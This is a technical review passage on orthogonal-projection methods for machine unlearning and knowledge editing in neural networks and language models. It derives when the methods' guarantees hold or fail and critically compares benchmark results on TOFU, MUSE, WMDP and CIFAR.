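The protection extends through the whole network by induction. Deletion does not change the network's input, so the first layer gives the same output as before on a retained example. The second layer therefore receives the same activations, and its own protection keeps its output unchanged. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the final output. This holds only if all other parameters, such as the constants that layers add to their outputs, stay fixed. In a transformer, the activations at every position in the text must also be protected, because attention combines information from different positions.

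Chen and colleagues rely on the principle that models whose weights differ only within the null space make identical predictions on the protected examples. Their theorem proves only that the retained loss stays approximately the same, because it uses a first-order expansion. The layer-by-layer argument gives the stronger result that the predictions are identical.

Keeping a layer's outputs exactly fixed rules out many more directions than protecting the loss to first order. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Making an update orthogonal to 100 loss gradients rules out at most 100 dimensions of change. Keeping the layer's output fixed for 100 independent activations rules out 100,000, because each activation constrains all 1,000 outputs. With 1,000 independent activations, the layer cannot change at all. Practical methods therefore ignore directions in which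 the retained activations are small, which makes their protection approximate.

### From image classes to language models

UNSC, the method of Chen and colleagues, records each layer's inputs for 256 images from every class. It protects enough of the other classes' main directions to cover at least 97% of the squared size of their combined basis vectors. It also relabels each forgotten image with the class, other than the true one, to which the original model gave the highest probability. This label estimates what a retrained model would predict and takes little compute. The table gives test accuracy, in percent, after deleting one CIFAR-10 class or ten CIFAR-100 classes.

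| Method | CIFAR-10, other classes | CIFAR-10, deleted class | CIFAR-100, other classes | CIFAR-100, deleted classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.1 | 79.9 | 75.4 | 72.1 |
| Retraining | 93.2 | 0 | 75.8 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 88.5 | 6.8 | 36.6 | 12.9 |
| Random labelling | 82.9 | 3.3 | 24.6 | 1.1 |
| UNSC | 92.8 | 0.7 | 76.2 | 1.8 |

A test on photographs of clothing separated the effect of projection from that of the new labels. Random labelling alone lowered accuracy on the other classes from 93.6% to 86.3%. Adding projection prevented almost all of this damage, keeping accuracy at about 93.3%. Replacing the random labels with UNSC's while keeping projection raised accuracy to 95.2%, the same as retraining.

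However, all these tests deleted whole classes, and UNSC does not protect the class being deleted. If a developer wanted to remove only half of the couch photographs, the other half would need the most protection but would have none unless the developer added its activations to the protected set.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, apply activation projection to language models with a method called UUE. They insert an adapter, a square matrix that initially leaves activations unchanged, into several middle layers and freeze the rest of the model. For each adapter, UUE then works as follows:

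1. Collect the retained activations as the columns of a matrix H.
2. Find the eigenvectors of HHᵀ, which are a set of orthogonal directions. The eigenvalue of each is the sum of the squared retained activations along it.
3. Select the directions whose eigenvalues are below a threshold γ.
4. Compute the best change E to the adapter that acts only on those directions.

This way of finding nearly unused directions also comes from continual learning, where a 2021 method used it to train networks in the null space of earlier activations.

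To forget an answer, UUE first finds a change to the activation that would make the original answer more likely, then pushes the adapter's output towards the exact opposite of the changed activation. This is a least-squares problem with a penalty on the size of E, so UUE can solve it directly instead of in many small steps. If the forget activations lie entirely in the protected directions, no permitted change can affect them.

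The guarantee is

‖EH‖ ≤ √γ · ‖E‖,

where the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With γ = 0.01, the setting in one of the experiments, the total change across the retained activations is at most a tenth of the size of E. The bound is approximate for a different reason from GU's. It does not depend on taking small steps, but it permits some movement along every direction that the retained activations use only slightly.

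The bound also covers each adapter separately, and later layers can amplify an error. Wang and colleagues compared adapters in different layers of the small model Phi-1.5B using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a model's answers match the reference wording. After they deleted two TOFU authors, the score on retained questions was 0.92 with adapters in layers 10 to 15 but 0.67 with adapters in layers 1 to 6. The choice of layers would have made no difference if the protection had been exact and covered all of those questions.

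### What should the update be orthogonal to?

| Protected directions | Methods | What stays the same on protected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Output gradients | Orthogonal gradient descent | The chosen outputs, to first order |
| Loss gradients | OrthoGrad, GU | The loss, to first order |
| Activations | Gradient projection memory, UNSC, UUE | Each layer's output, exactly if no retained direction is left out |

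Output gradients protect the model's behaviour most directly, but a language model has an output for every word in its vocabulary at every position in the text. A loss gradient saves memory by combining an example's output gradients into one vector, but individual outputs can then change while the loss stays the same.

Loss gradients also shrink as a model learns. Suppose a model is 99% sure of a correct yes-or-no answer, so its log-odds are about 4.6. The slope of the loss is then only 0.01 per unit of log-odds. By a first-order estimate, lowering the log-odds to zero would raise the loss by about 0.05, but the true increase is 0.68. OrthoGrad partly avoids this problem because it rescales the gradients to length 1, so it protects the direction of even a small gradient, though a gradient of exactly zero has no direction to protect. In methods that average gradients over a batch, poorly learned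 examples can also outweigh well-learned ones.

GU has this problem at its first step. It protects gradients of a penalty that measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. The two models are identical at the start, so the penalty's gradient is zero and there is nothing to protect until the model drifts. GU then collects a few averaged gradients, such as eight, and applies the projection only to the last few layers and the output layer, but the theorem requires orthogonality to the gradient of every retained example.

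Activations do not have this weakness, because they need not shrink when the model knows the answer well.

CIR ("collapse of irrelevant representations"), a 2025 method, does not use a protected retain set. It finds directions common to many activations and backward signals, and removes them from both factors of the outer product before computing the update. The aim is to leave only what is specific to the fact being deleted.

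A layer with three inputs can show the difference. Suppose the first input is active for all text, the second for a topic and the third for one fact. The fact to be forgotten has the activation (3, 1, 0.5), a neighbour on the same topic has (3, 1, 0), and an unrelated text has (3, 0, 0). Each update in the table is scaled to change the layer's output for the forgotten fact by 1.

| Part of the forgotten activation used | Change for the neighbour | Change for the unrelated text | Length of the update |
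|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Without the common direction | 0.80 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Orthogonal to both retained activations | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

Removing the common direction fully protects the unrelated text, but the neighbour's output still changes by 80% of the intended amount. CIR would protect the neighbour too if it also treated the topic as common. Its protection of neighbouring knowledge therefore depends on how many directions it removes. Projection against retained activations, by contrast, protects any neighbour whose activation the developer has included.

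### Results on language models

Zhou and colleagues tested GU on TOFU by adding it to eight existing deletion methods. They used three Llama models and deleted 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, which gave 72 comparisons. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's extraction strength after 5% of the authors were deleted. Extraction strength is a score from 0 to 1 for how easily a model can reproduce the exact answers. Before deletion, the model scored 0.85 on the retained authors and 0.89 on the authors to be forgotten. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that does not use the original model's probabilities.

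| Method | Retained, without GU | Retained, with GU | Forgotten, without GU | Forgotten, with GU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| UNDIAL | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Gradient difference | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| NPO | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Across all 72 comparisons, the retained score rose in 66. Forgetting improved in 38, stayed the same in 13 and got worse in 21.

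The theory predicts better retention but not better forgetting, because to first order a projected step cannot lower the forget objective faster than the full step. Adam may account for some of the improvement, since it enlarges the steps for parameters with persistently small gradients. In a test on the 1-billion-parameter model, SimNPO's forget score was 0.28 without GU and 0.12 with it, whether GU protected one direction or 32. It is therefore unclear how much of GU's benefit comes from protecting a retained subspace.

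On MUSE, a benchmark for removing books or news articles, GU's gains depended on the data. GU lowered SimNPO's extraction strength on the forget set from 0.14 to 0.08 for books and from 0.18 to 0.10 for news. The ROUGE score on retained questions rose from 0.51 to 0.60 for books but only from 0.411 to 0.414 for news. Adding GU to NPO made both results slightly worse on news.

On the WMDP cybersecurity questions, adding GU to SimNPO lowered accuracy only from 41.92% to 41.77%, or about three questions out of 1,987. Zhou and colleagues report this as a 0.36% reduction, which is a relative change. SimNPO had removed little to begin with, since the original model scored 44.5%. Adding GU to WGA, a weighted form of gradient ascent, prevented the general collapse, raising MMLU accuracy from 25.5% to 55.0%. But it also raised accuracy on the hazardous questions from 24.6% to 38.2%, undoing about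 two-thirds of the reduction WGA had achieved.

UUE also did better on TOFU, though only modestly better than the strongest alternatives. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for Llama-2-7B after unlearning 5% of the authors. ME+GD makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible while also training it on retained data, and IDK trains the model to give answers such as "I don't know".

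| Model | Forgotten authors | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Retrained | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| IDK | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| ME+GD | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| UUE | 0.48 | 0.89 |

UUE came closest to the retrained model on both scores, but its score on the retained authors was 0.09 lower. TOFU also has a statistical test of whether the unlearned and retrained models behave alike. UUE's p-value was about 0.00000004, so the two models were clearly different. The other methods did worse on this test.

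For their WMDP experiments, Wang and colleagues measured general knowledge with MMLU subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, so the scores partly reflect damage to neighbouring knowledge. The table gives Zephyr-7B's accuracy in percent, and random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 | 44.5 | 60.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
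| NPO | 48.2 | 34.1 | 44.0 |
| RMU | 40.9 | 30.4 | 42.4 |
| UUE | 37.0 | 33.8 | 48.7 |

UUE's updates avoided the main retained directions, but it still lost 12 points on the selected MMLU subjects compared with the original model, while RMU lost 18. The retained data was general Wikipedia text, which may contain little of the specialist knowledge that the MMLU questions tested. The comparison may also overstate UUE's advantage, because RMU may have been poorly tuned for this experiment. The RMU model that Ko and colleagues tested lost only 1.1 points on MMLU as a whole, although the choice of subjects may explain part of the difference. On the larger model Yi-34B, UUE removed more hazardous knowledge than RMU but scored only 0.4 points higher on MMLU.

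In a separate test on TOFU, removing the projection from UUE substantially lowered the scores on retained knowledge and made unlearning less effective. This is better evidence for projection than the comparisons with other methods, because nothing else about UUE changed. The test does not show which kind of projection works best. Zhou and colleagues left OrthoGrad and UNSC out of their experiments because they considered faithful versions too computationally demanding or impractical for large language models, and Wang and colleagues did not compare UUE with GU.

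## When do the orthogonality guarantees fail?

Projection keeps retained outputs unchanged only under conditions that real deletions only partly meet. Methods that project loss gradients need small update steps and a projection suited to the optimizer. All methods need a representative sample of the retained examples and enough unused directions for the deletion. Repeated deletions can use up those directions.

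### Drift from long steps

Even after projection, a short update changes the retained loss by approximately

½ h ‖Δθ‖²,

where h is the curvature of the loss along the update, meaning how fast the slope changes with distance. A protected update has length δ/sin θ, where θ is the angle between the forgotten and retained inputs, so a single step leaves a change of

½ h δ² / sin²θ.

For the same h, this is 33 times as large at 10 degrees as at 90 degrees, and about 3,300 times as large at 1 degree.

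Splitting the update into N equal steps, with the retained gradients recomputed before each, divides the drift by N. Deletion at 10 degrees therefore needs 33 steps to cause as little drift as a single step at 90 degrees. If the step length is fixed, a smaller angle θ requires more steps, and the total drift grows as 1/sin θ, so it is 5.8 times as large at 10 degrees as at 90. Near a minimum of the retained loss, no direction has negative curvature, so the drift from successive steps adds up instead of cancelling.

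This second-order change matters most for examples that the model already fits exactly. Their loss gradients are zero, so projecting against them leaves the update unchanged. The update then raises the squared error on such an example by about (∇f · Δθ)², the squared interference. All of this damage is second-order, so the first-order guarantee ignores it. Projecting against the gradient of the model's output instead of the loss would prevent it.

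Zhou and colleagues give a condition for safe steps. Their method, GU, combines the projected forget step with a step that lowers the retained loss. If the two have equal weight, the combined step is certain to lower the retained loss when its step size is below

2‖g_r‖² / [C(‖g_⊥‖² + ‖g_r‖²)].

Here g_r is the retained gradient, g_⊥ is the projected forget gradient, and C limits how fast the retained gradient can change. If C and ‖g_⊥‖ are both 1, the step size can be at most 1 when the retained gradient has length 1, and at most 0.02 when it has length 0.1. This maximum approaches zero as the retained gradient does. In practice, GU uses the optimizer's ordinary learning rate and does not search for a step size that meets the condition.

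An optional rule in GU also weakens the first-order guarantee. The rule restores part of the removed component along any direction where the forget and retained gradients have opposite signs. Zhou and colleagues say this lowers the retained loss, but they appear to have the sign wrong. If the forget gradient along a direction is −1 and the retained gradient is +1, a step against the forget gradient moves in the positive direction and raises the retained loss. Elsewhere in the paper, they concede that such a rule may forfeit the guarantee.

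There is also evidence that a linear approximation at the starting point describes deletion poorly. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) tested models at points along the straight line between the original and unlearned parameters. Behaviour often stayed close to the original for much of the line, and strong forgetting appeared only in particular regions. Word-for-word recall also tended to fall before knowledge of the facts did. These results don't measure curvature directly, because scores can change suddenly even when the underlying probabilities change smoothly. But they support recomputing the gradients during unlearning.

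### Optimizers that change the direction

Adam's rescaling of each parameter's gradient can undo an ordinary projection. Let D be the diagonal matrix of its factors, r a retained gradient and g the gradient of the objective that deletion minimizes. Adam moves the parameters against Dg′, where g′ is the projected gradient, so the retained loss stays constant to first order only if r · Dg′ = 0. The projection that achieves this is

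g′ = g − [(r · Dg) / (r · Dr)] r.

This is GU's change of metric, with Adam's factors as the weights in the dot product.

A simpler method is to project Adam's step in the ordinary way after Adam computes it. This also protects the retained loss, but it can reverse the deletion. Suppose g is (2, 1), r is (1, 1) and Adam's scaling factors are 1 and 4. Adam rescales g to (2, 4), and removing the component along r leaves (−1, 1). Subtracting this vector from the parameters raises the deletion objective by 1. With the changed metric, g′ is (0.8, −0.2), which Adam rescales to (0.8, −0.8). Subtracting this vector instead lowers the objective by 0.8. To first order, the changed metric always lowers the objective unless the projected gradient is zero.

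The correction doesn't account for Adam's momentum, which averages the latest gradient with earlier ones, typically giving the earlier ones 90% of the weight. The earlier gradients were orthogonal to the retained gradients at the time, but the retained gradients may have changed direction since. Projecting the average instead of only the latest gradient, using the changed metric, would fix this.

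Zhou and colleagues compared the two metrics using SimNPO with GU on TOFU. The table gives extraction strength, which should be high for retained authors and low for forgotten ones.

| Model size | Retained, ordinary metric | Retained, Adam's metric | Forgotten, ordinary metric | Forgotten, Adam's metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 3 billion | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

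Adam's metric did slightly better on both models, but the score of 0.21 for the smaller model is hard to reconcile with scores of about 0.12 elsewhere in the paper for the same method, so differences of 0.05 are weak evidence. On the larger model, SimNPO without GU scored 0.75 on retained authors and 0.39 on forgotten ones, so the ordinary projection already accounted for most of the improvement in forgetting.

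GU also worked with stochastic gradient descent, which does not rescale individual parameters. With this optimizer, GU lowered the forget score from 0.42 to 0.20 and raised the retained score from 0.72 to 0.74. Adam's rescaling therefore cannot be the main reason GU improves forgetting.

### Retained examples outside the sample

Projection protects the examples whose gradients or activations the method has collected, but it can increase the damage to others. In the following linear model, all inputs have length 1. Inputs R and N both have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the forgotten input F, but the developer has sampled only R.

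| Input | Vector | Change without projection | Change with R protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (forget) | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| R (retained, sampled) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0 |
| N (retained, not sampled) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Without projection, the update is (1, 0). Protecting R changes it to (1, −1.33), which doubles the change for N, the neighbour that the developer missed. N now changes more than the input the developer wanted to forget.

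Let c_NF, c_RF and c_NR be the cosines between the pairs of inputs. For a change of δ in the forgotten output, the change for N after projection is

δ (c_NF − c_RF c_NR) / (1 − c_RF²).

This is zero when c_NF = c_RF c_NR, meaning N overlaps with F only through what both share with R. A sample can therefore protect examples outside it, but only if it contains the directions those examples share with the forget set.

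Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the retained subspace from a small batch causes an error, which they say grows with the sine of the principal angle between the full subspace and the estimate. But if the estimate has fewer dimensions than the full subspace, at least one retained direction is at 90 degrees to the estimate and has no protection. In their tests, GU stored between one and 32 directions for each selected group of parameters, while TOFU has 3,800 retained question-answer pairs after 5% of its authors are deleted. A small basis may still prevent much of the damage, since Hidekel and Raviv found that forgetting in continual learning was concentrated in a few patterns of change.

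Wang and colleagues tested coverage directly with UUE, their method for projecting activations. They deleted 1% of TOFU's fictitious authors from Phi-1.5B while using fewer and fewer Wikipedia passages to build the retained subspace. Scores on retained knowledge stayed about the same until the sample became much smaller, then fell, while forgetting hardly changed. So the method does not need a passage for every fact, at least on this benchmark. The test did not vary the range of subjects the passages covered.

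The best safeguard for examples outside the sample is to keep the update small. In a linear layer, no output can change by more than the length of the input times the size of the update, even for inputs nobody has sampled. UUE penalises large updates for this reason. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the penalty, retained scores generally improved but forgetting became weaker. Projection against close neighbours makes the update larger, so protecting the sampled examples can conflict with limiting the damage to all others.

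### Null spaces that are only nearly null

Methods that protect activations avoid second-order drift within a layer, but they need directions orthogonal to every retained activation, and these may not exist. The same problem arises in model editing, which changes individual facts in a language model. *AlphaEdit* (2024) treats a weight matrix as a memory that maps keys (activations that identify a subject) to values (which later layers use to produce the answer). It collects 100,000 keys for existing knowledge and projects each edit onto their null space, so in theory the edit cannot change their values.

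A key in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 entries. Unless exact linear relationships hold among the entries, 100,000 such keys span the whole space and leave no null space. *EvoEdit* (2025) notes that singular values are rarely exactly zero, so null-space methods treat every direction whose singular value is below a threshold, such as 0.01, as unused.

A small example shows what the threshold controls. Suppose a layer has three directions, along which the squared retained activations sum to 100, 1 and 0.01. A forgotten activation of length 1 has 90%, 9% and 1% of its squared length along them. Each update below changes one output for the forgotten activation by 1. The last column gives the square root of the summed squared changes in that output over all retained activations.

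| Permitted directions | Length of the update | Total retained change |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| The two least used | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Only the least used | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| All three, minimizing the retained change | 9.1 | 0.95 |

A stricter threshold reduces the change for sampled activations, but it lengthens the update, which increases the risk to everything outside the sample. The last row uses no threshold and shows the update with the smallest total change for retained data. This update is shorter and less harmful than the one confined to the least used direction, so a hard projection is not always the best way to avoid directions that retained data uses.

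According to *FisherEdit* (2026), AlphaEdit replaces the standard editing objective's penalty on changes to preserved keys with a projection. *FisherEdit* identifies three possible reasons why AlphaEdit preserves knowledge: the projection, the strength of the remaining penalty on the update, and the threshold. Good results from the whole method don't show which of these is responsible.

Wang and colleagues varied UUE's threshold, γ, in the same TOFU test with Phi-1.5B. The table gives ROUGE-L scores.

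| Threshold γ | Forgotten authors | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.332 | 0.923 |
| 0.01 | 0.318 | 0.923 |
| 0.1 | 0.315 | 0.908 |

The trade-off is in the expected direction but small. Raising γ from 0.001 to 0.1 loosens the bound on the retained change tenfold for an update of the same size, yet the retained score fell by only 0.015. Either few directions lie between the two thresholds or the bound greatly overstates the damage. Wang and colleagues do not report how many directions each threshold left free, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

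The effect of a given threshold also depends on how much retained text the developer uses. UUE compares the threshold with the sum of squared activations over all of that text. Using twice as much similar text doubles the sum in every direction, so some directions that were free before now exceed the threshold. Comparing the threshold with the average instead would avoid this problem.

### When no permitted update can delete the target

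Too much protection causes the opposite failure. Deletion becomes difficult when the forget activations lie mostly in the protected subspace, and impossible when they lie entirely in it. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) identifies this weakness in AlphaEdit, where projection weakens an edit if its key has a large component in the directions that existing knowledge uses most.

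Zhou and colleagues reply that projection does not weaken forgetting, because the projected step still lowers the forget objective unless the whole forget gradient lies in the retained subspace. The objective does still fall, but more slowly. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with OrthoGrad, where projection left 24% of the gradient's length, a projected step would make only about 6% as much progress as an unprojected one with the same step size. More steps can make up for this, but they also cause more drift.

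Their stronger reply is that if nothing remains of the forget gradient after projection, no method can lower the forget objective to first order while keeping every protected loss constant. The two requirements then conflict, and a better projection algorithm would not change that. The developer would have to protect less, change other layers or accept some damage.

The choice of which layers to change can make a large difference. When Wang and colleagues placed UUE's adapters in layers 10 to 15 of Phi-1.5B, the score on forgotten authors was 0.32. With the adapters in layers 18 to 23, it was 0.66, while the retained score stayed at about 0.92. They suggest that changes in the last layers have too little room to suppress the knowledge. A shortage of free directions in those layers would produce the same pattern.

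### Repeated deletion

Deletion requests arrive over time, but many methods assume a single request. The *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) points out that AlphaEdit computes its null space once, from a fixed sample of preserved knowledge. If the protection is only approximate, each update can slightly change the activations in later layers, so a basis computed at the start gradually becomes outdated. A developer can recompute it, but must also keep later updates from undoing earlier deletions, which further reduces the directions available for new updates.

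*On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "plasticity collapse" to mean a network's declining ability to forget over a series of deletion requests. Later deletions can become less effective, or deleted knowledge can come back without any new training on it.

Their theory covers linear models and networks in the lazy regime. For one gradient step per request, the parameters first undergo multiplication by the matrix

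A = I + M_F − λM_R,

and then shift by an amount that depends on the labels. M_F and M_R describe how strongly the forget and retained inputs use each direction, scaled by the step size, and λ is the weight of the retained loss. If successive requests share some directions, and M_F exceeds λM_R there by at least ρ, A stretches vectors in those directions by a factor of at least 1 + ρ each time. With ρ = 0.05, that is more than an elevenfold increase after 50 requests.

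Shi and colleagues argue that a network must limit this growth to stay accurate. If it makes smaller changes in the shared directions, new deletions fail, and if later changes cancel earlier ones, old knowledge returns. However, the theorems prove only that the growth occurs, not that training limits it in either way. The growth also depends on λ. For a forget set drawn at random, M_F and M_R are nearly equal on average, so the matrix stretches vectors when λ is below 1 and shrinks them when λ is above 1 and the steps are small.

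Shi and colleagues tested five methods on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The methods included random labelling and gradient ascent combined with training on retained data, but none used orthogonal projection. In one experiment, each request was to delete a random 1% of the training images. Averaged over the methods, accuracy on the last forget set was about 33.2% higher than when the same method handled a single request. Shi and colleagues count any rise in this accuracy as worse forgetting, but a retrained model should recognize randomly deleted images about as well as test images. The rise alone therefore does not show that the models moved further from the retraining reference.

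Deleting whole classes gives clearer evidence, because a model retrained without a class would never assign an image to it. Three of the methods became less effective as requests accumulated. With random labelling and SalUn, which changes only the parameters most relevant to the forget set, the model began to recognise deleted classes again. For SalUn, this happened to most of the classes deleted between the 35th and 60th requests. The results on CIFAR-100 varied more. Some methods forgot too little even on the first request, and others damaged performance on the retained data so much that Shi and colleagues excluded them from the analysis.

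The parameter updates also became smaller when later deletions failed, and a shrinking share of each update lay along the main direction common to the series. This fits the theory, but Shi and colleagues estimated that direction from all the updates together. The largest updates influence the estimate most, so smaller ones would tend to match it less well anyway.

In *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA*, Rahulamathavan, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) tested whether orthogonal updates can prevent repeated deletions from interfering with one another. They deleted up to 30 classes, one at a time, from a CIFAR-100 classifier. For each class, they trained a LoRA adapter on the last layer to recognize that class, then subtracted the adapter from the weights. During training, a projection kept each adapter's input directions orthogonal to those of all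 earlier adapters.

This limits how much the updates can add up. If u₁, u₂ and so on are orthogonal directions of length 1, then for any input x

(x · u₁)² + (x · u₂)² + … ≤ ‖x‖².

If the 30 updates are orthogonal, a retained input cannot have a large component along all of them, whereas overlapping updates can all affect it strongly. The projection still does not guarantee that any retained output stays the same, because it protects earlier updates and not the retained activations.

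The table compares orthogonal adapters with adapters trained without the orthogonality constraint, both subtracted at full strength. All figures are percentages. The original model's accuracy on retained classes was 60.4%.

| Classes deleted | Retained, unconstrained | Deleted, unconstrained | Retained, orthogonal | Deleted, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.8 | 0 | 58.0 | 33.8 |
| 10 | 37.6 | 1.2 | 57.2 | 48.4 |
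| 20 | 25.2 | 0.3 | 58.2 | 48.0 |
| 30 | 12.7 | 0.8 | 58.1 | 53.8 |

Orthogonality prevented the collapse on retained classes, but it also prevented most of the deletion. After 30 requests, the model recognized images of deleted classes almost as often as images of retained ones. Rahulamathavan and colleagues describe the unlearning as strong, but these results do not support that description.

The last layer has 64 inputs and each adapter can use four directions, so 16 adapters could fill the space. Rahulamathavan and colleagues report that the free space stopped shrinking at around the 16th deletion, but with about 23 dimensions left. The earlier adapters must have used fewer than three new directions each on average. Most of the weakening in deletion happened before then, and accuracy on deleted classes had already reached 48.4% after ten requests, when the adapters could have used at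 most 40 directions. Deletion plausibly weakened this early because the classes share features, so earlier adapters already use the directions most useful for deleting a new class.

A larger layer would have room for more deletions, and similar requests could share directions. A developer could also keep the original model and restart from it each time, deleting all the forget sets together. No earlier updates would then take up space, so only the retained data would restrict the new update. But the developer would have to store the original model and the forget sets, including any personal data that people had asked the company to erase.

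## Does a larger network make deletion safer?

A larger layer has more directions available for deletion, so a larger network might be expected to suffer less damage. But "larger" can refer to three different properties:

- The number of parameters relative to the training data. With enough parameters, a network is overparameterized and can fit every example.
- The width of a layer relative to the number of features it represents. A layer with 4,096 activations has room for at most 4,096 features at right angles to one another.
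- Closeness to the lazy regime, in which gradients barely change during training. Very wide networks are often lazy, but not always.

These properties can vary separately. Extra layers add parameters without making any layer wider, and extra training data makes a network less overparameterized without changing the network. A developer can also make a network lazier by rescaling its output and learning rate, without changing the number of parameters.

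### Extra parameters in a linear model

*The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) derives an exact formula for the effect of extra parameters on two related regression tasks. Both tasks have the same targets, but the second task's inputs are a partly rotated copy of the first's. The model has p parameters, each task's inputs span d dimensions, and the rotation acts at random on m of the p dimensions. The dissimilarity of the tasks is α = m/p, which is 0 for identical tasks and 1 when the rotation acts on every dimension.

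The model learns the first task and then the second, each to zero error. Forgetting is the model's squared error on the first task after it learns the second, averaged over random rotations, for the worst-case inputs. A model that always outputs zero has an error of 1 on this scale.

When p is much larger than d, forgetting is

α²(1 − α)²,

which peaks at 0.0625 when α is 0.5. At the interpolation threshold, where p equals d and the model has just enough parameters to fit one task, forgetting is 2α. The table gives values from the general formula, leaving out terms that shrink as p grows.

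| Dissimilarity α | p = d | p = 2d | p = 10d | p much larger than d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.061 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.119 | 0 |

Extra parameters eliminate forgetting between fully rotated tasks. But at α = 0.5, they stop helping once there are about ten times as many parameters as data dimensions.

The formula for very large p follows from multiplying the overlap by the residual. For one input of length 1 with target 1, the rotation leaves a share 1 − α of the squared length in place and turns the rest in a nearly orthogonal direction, so the cosine between the old and new inputs is 1 − α. After learning the old task, the model outputs 1 − α on the new input, which leaves a residual of α. Correcting this residual changes the old output by α(1 − α), and squaring that change gives the formula. An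 α of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, where forgetting also peaked in the earlier example with equal targets.

The result at the threshold seems to contradict Evron and colleagues' finding that intermediate similarity is worst. Goldfarb and colleagues explain that the earlier analysis fixes the angle between the tasks, while theirs rotates one task at random. Two random directions are typically about 45 degrees apart in two dimensions but almost 90 degrees apart in thousands. A full rotation therefore produces moderately similar tasks in a small model and nearly orthogonal ones in a large model.

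They found a similar pattern in small neural networks that learned handwritten digits and then the same digits with a central square of pixels shuffled. With 400 neurons per hidden layer, forgetting was worst when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide in a 28-pixel-wide image. With only 20 neurons, the peak was less pronounced, and shuffling the whole image caused about as much forgetting as shuffling part of it.

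### Which knowledge do extra parameters protect?

Deletion differs from this setting because it imposes new answers on the forget set. By the earlier formula, changing the forgotten output by δ in the large linear model does squared damage of δ²(1 − α)² to a retained input with dissimilarity α, and adding parameters does not reduce it. At α = 0.1 and δ = 1, the squared damage is 0.81, compared with forgetting of 0.008 when the targets agree.

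A larger network makes deletion safer for unrelated knowledge. The squared cosine between two random directions in p dimensions averages 1/p, so ten times as many parameters means a tenth of the average squared damage to unrelated inputs. But similar inputs overlap because of what they have in common, and that overlap need not shrink as p grows.

The same distinction applies to orthogonal projection. If 900 retained inputs point in random directions, projection leaves on average 10% of the forgotten input's squared length in a model with 1,000 parameters and 91% in one with 10,000. The protected update is then about 3.2 times as long as an unprotected one in the smaller model and about 5% longer in the larger. But if one retained input lies 10 degrees from the forgotten one, the protected update is at least 5.8 times as long in either model.

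These calculations treat every parameter as an input dimension. Goldfarb and colleagues caution that their measure of overparameterization differs from the width of a deep network, which can also learn new features.

### When the original model already fits everything

Extra parameters also create a problem for deletion methods. If a model fits every training example exactly, the gradient of the loss is zero on both the forget set and the retain set. Block and colleagues prove that a step built from these gradients then leaves the model unchanged, apart from any random noise the method adds. The result covers gradient ascent, fine-tuning on retained data and combinations of the two. Because the original model already minimizes the loss on the retained data, they define the unlearned model as the simplest one that fits that data.

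In linear regression, "simplest" can mean the shortest parameter vector. If the original model has the shortest vector that fits all the data, projecting that vector onto the span of the retained inputs gives the unlearned model. In the earlier example, the retained input is (1, 0) and the original parameters are (2, 1). Removing the part orthogonal to the retained input gives (2, 0), the same as retraining. This calculation doesn't use the forgotten input or a target for it, so it avoids the target mismatch that Dolgova and Stich identified.

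However, the calculation works only if it includes every retained direction. If the retain set also contained (0, 1) and the developer left it out of the calculation, the output for that input would fall from 1 to 0. The projection methods described earlier remove the part of a forget update that lies along retained directions, whereas this method shrinks everything outside the span of those directions.

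MinNorm-OG applies the idea to neural networks. For each batch of retained data, it can take these steps:

1. Compute the gradients of the model's outputs on a few retained examples.
2. Find the change Δ that minimizes ‖θ + Δ‖² + λ‖Δ‖² while staying orthogonal to those gradients, where θ is the current parameter vector.
3. Add Δ to the parameters.
4. Take an ordinary training step on the retained batch, to repair errors caused by the linear approximation.

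The solution in step 2 is Δ = −θ⊥/(1 + λ), where θ⊥ is the part of θ orthogonal to the sampled gradients. With λ = 0 the method removes all of this part, and with λ = 9 it removes a tenth. Block and colleagues often skip the first three steps for many passes through the data and only train on the retained examples.

They prove three main results about the underlying optimization problem:

- For a linear model, the solution is exactly the simplest model that fits the retained data.
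- For a network of several linear layers, the solution is also exact if only the first layer may change and "simplest" refers to the overall linear function.
- For a network with one nonlinear hidden layer, "simplest" means having the fewest active neurons. If only the output weights may change, the result fits all retained examples and has at most as many active neurons as there are retained examples.

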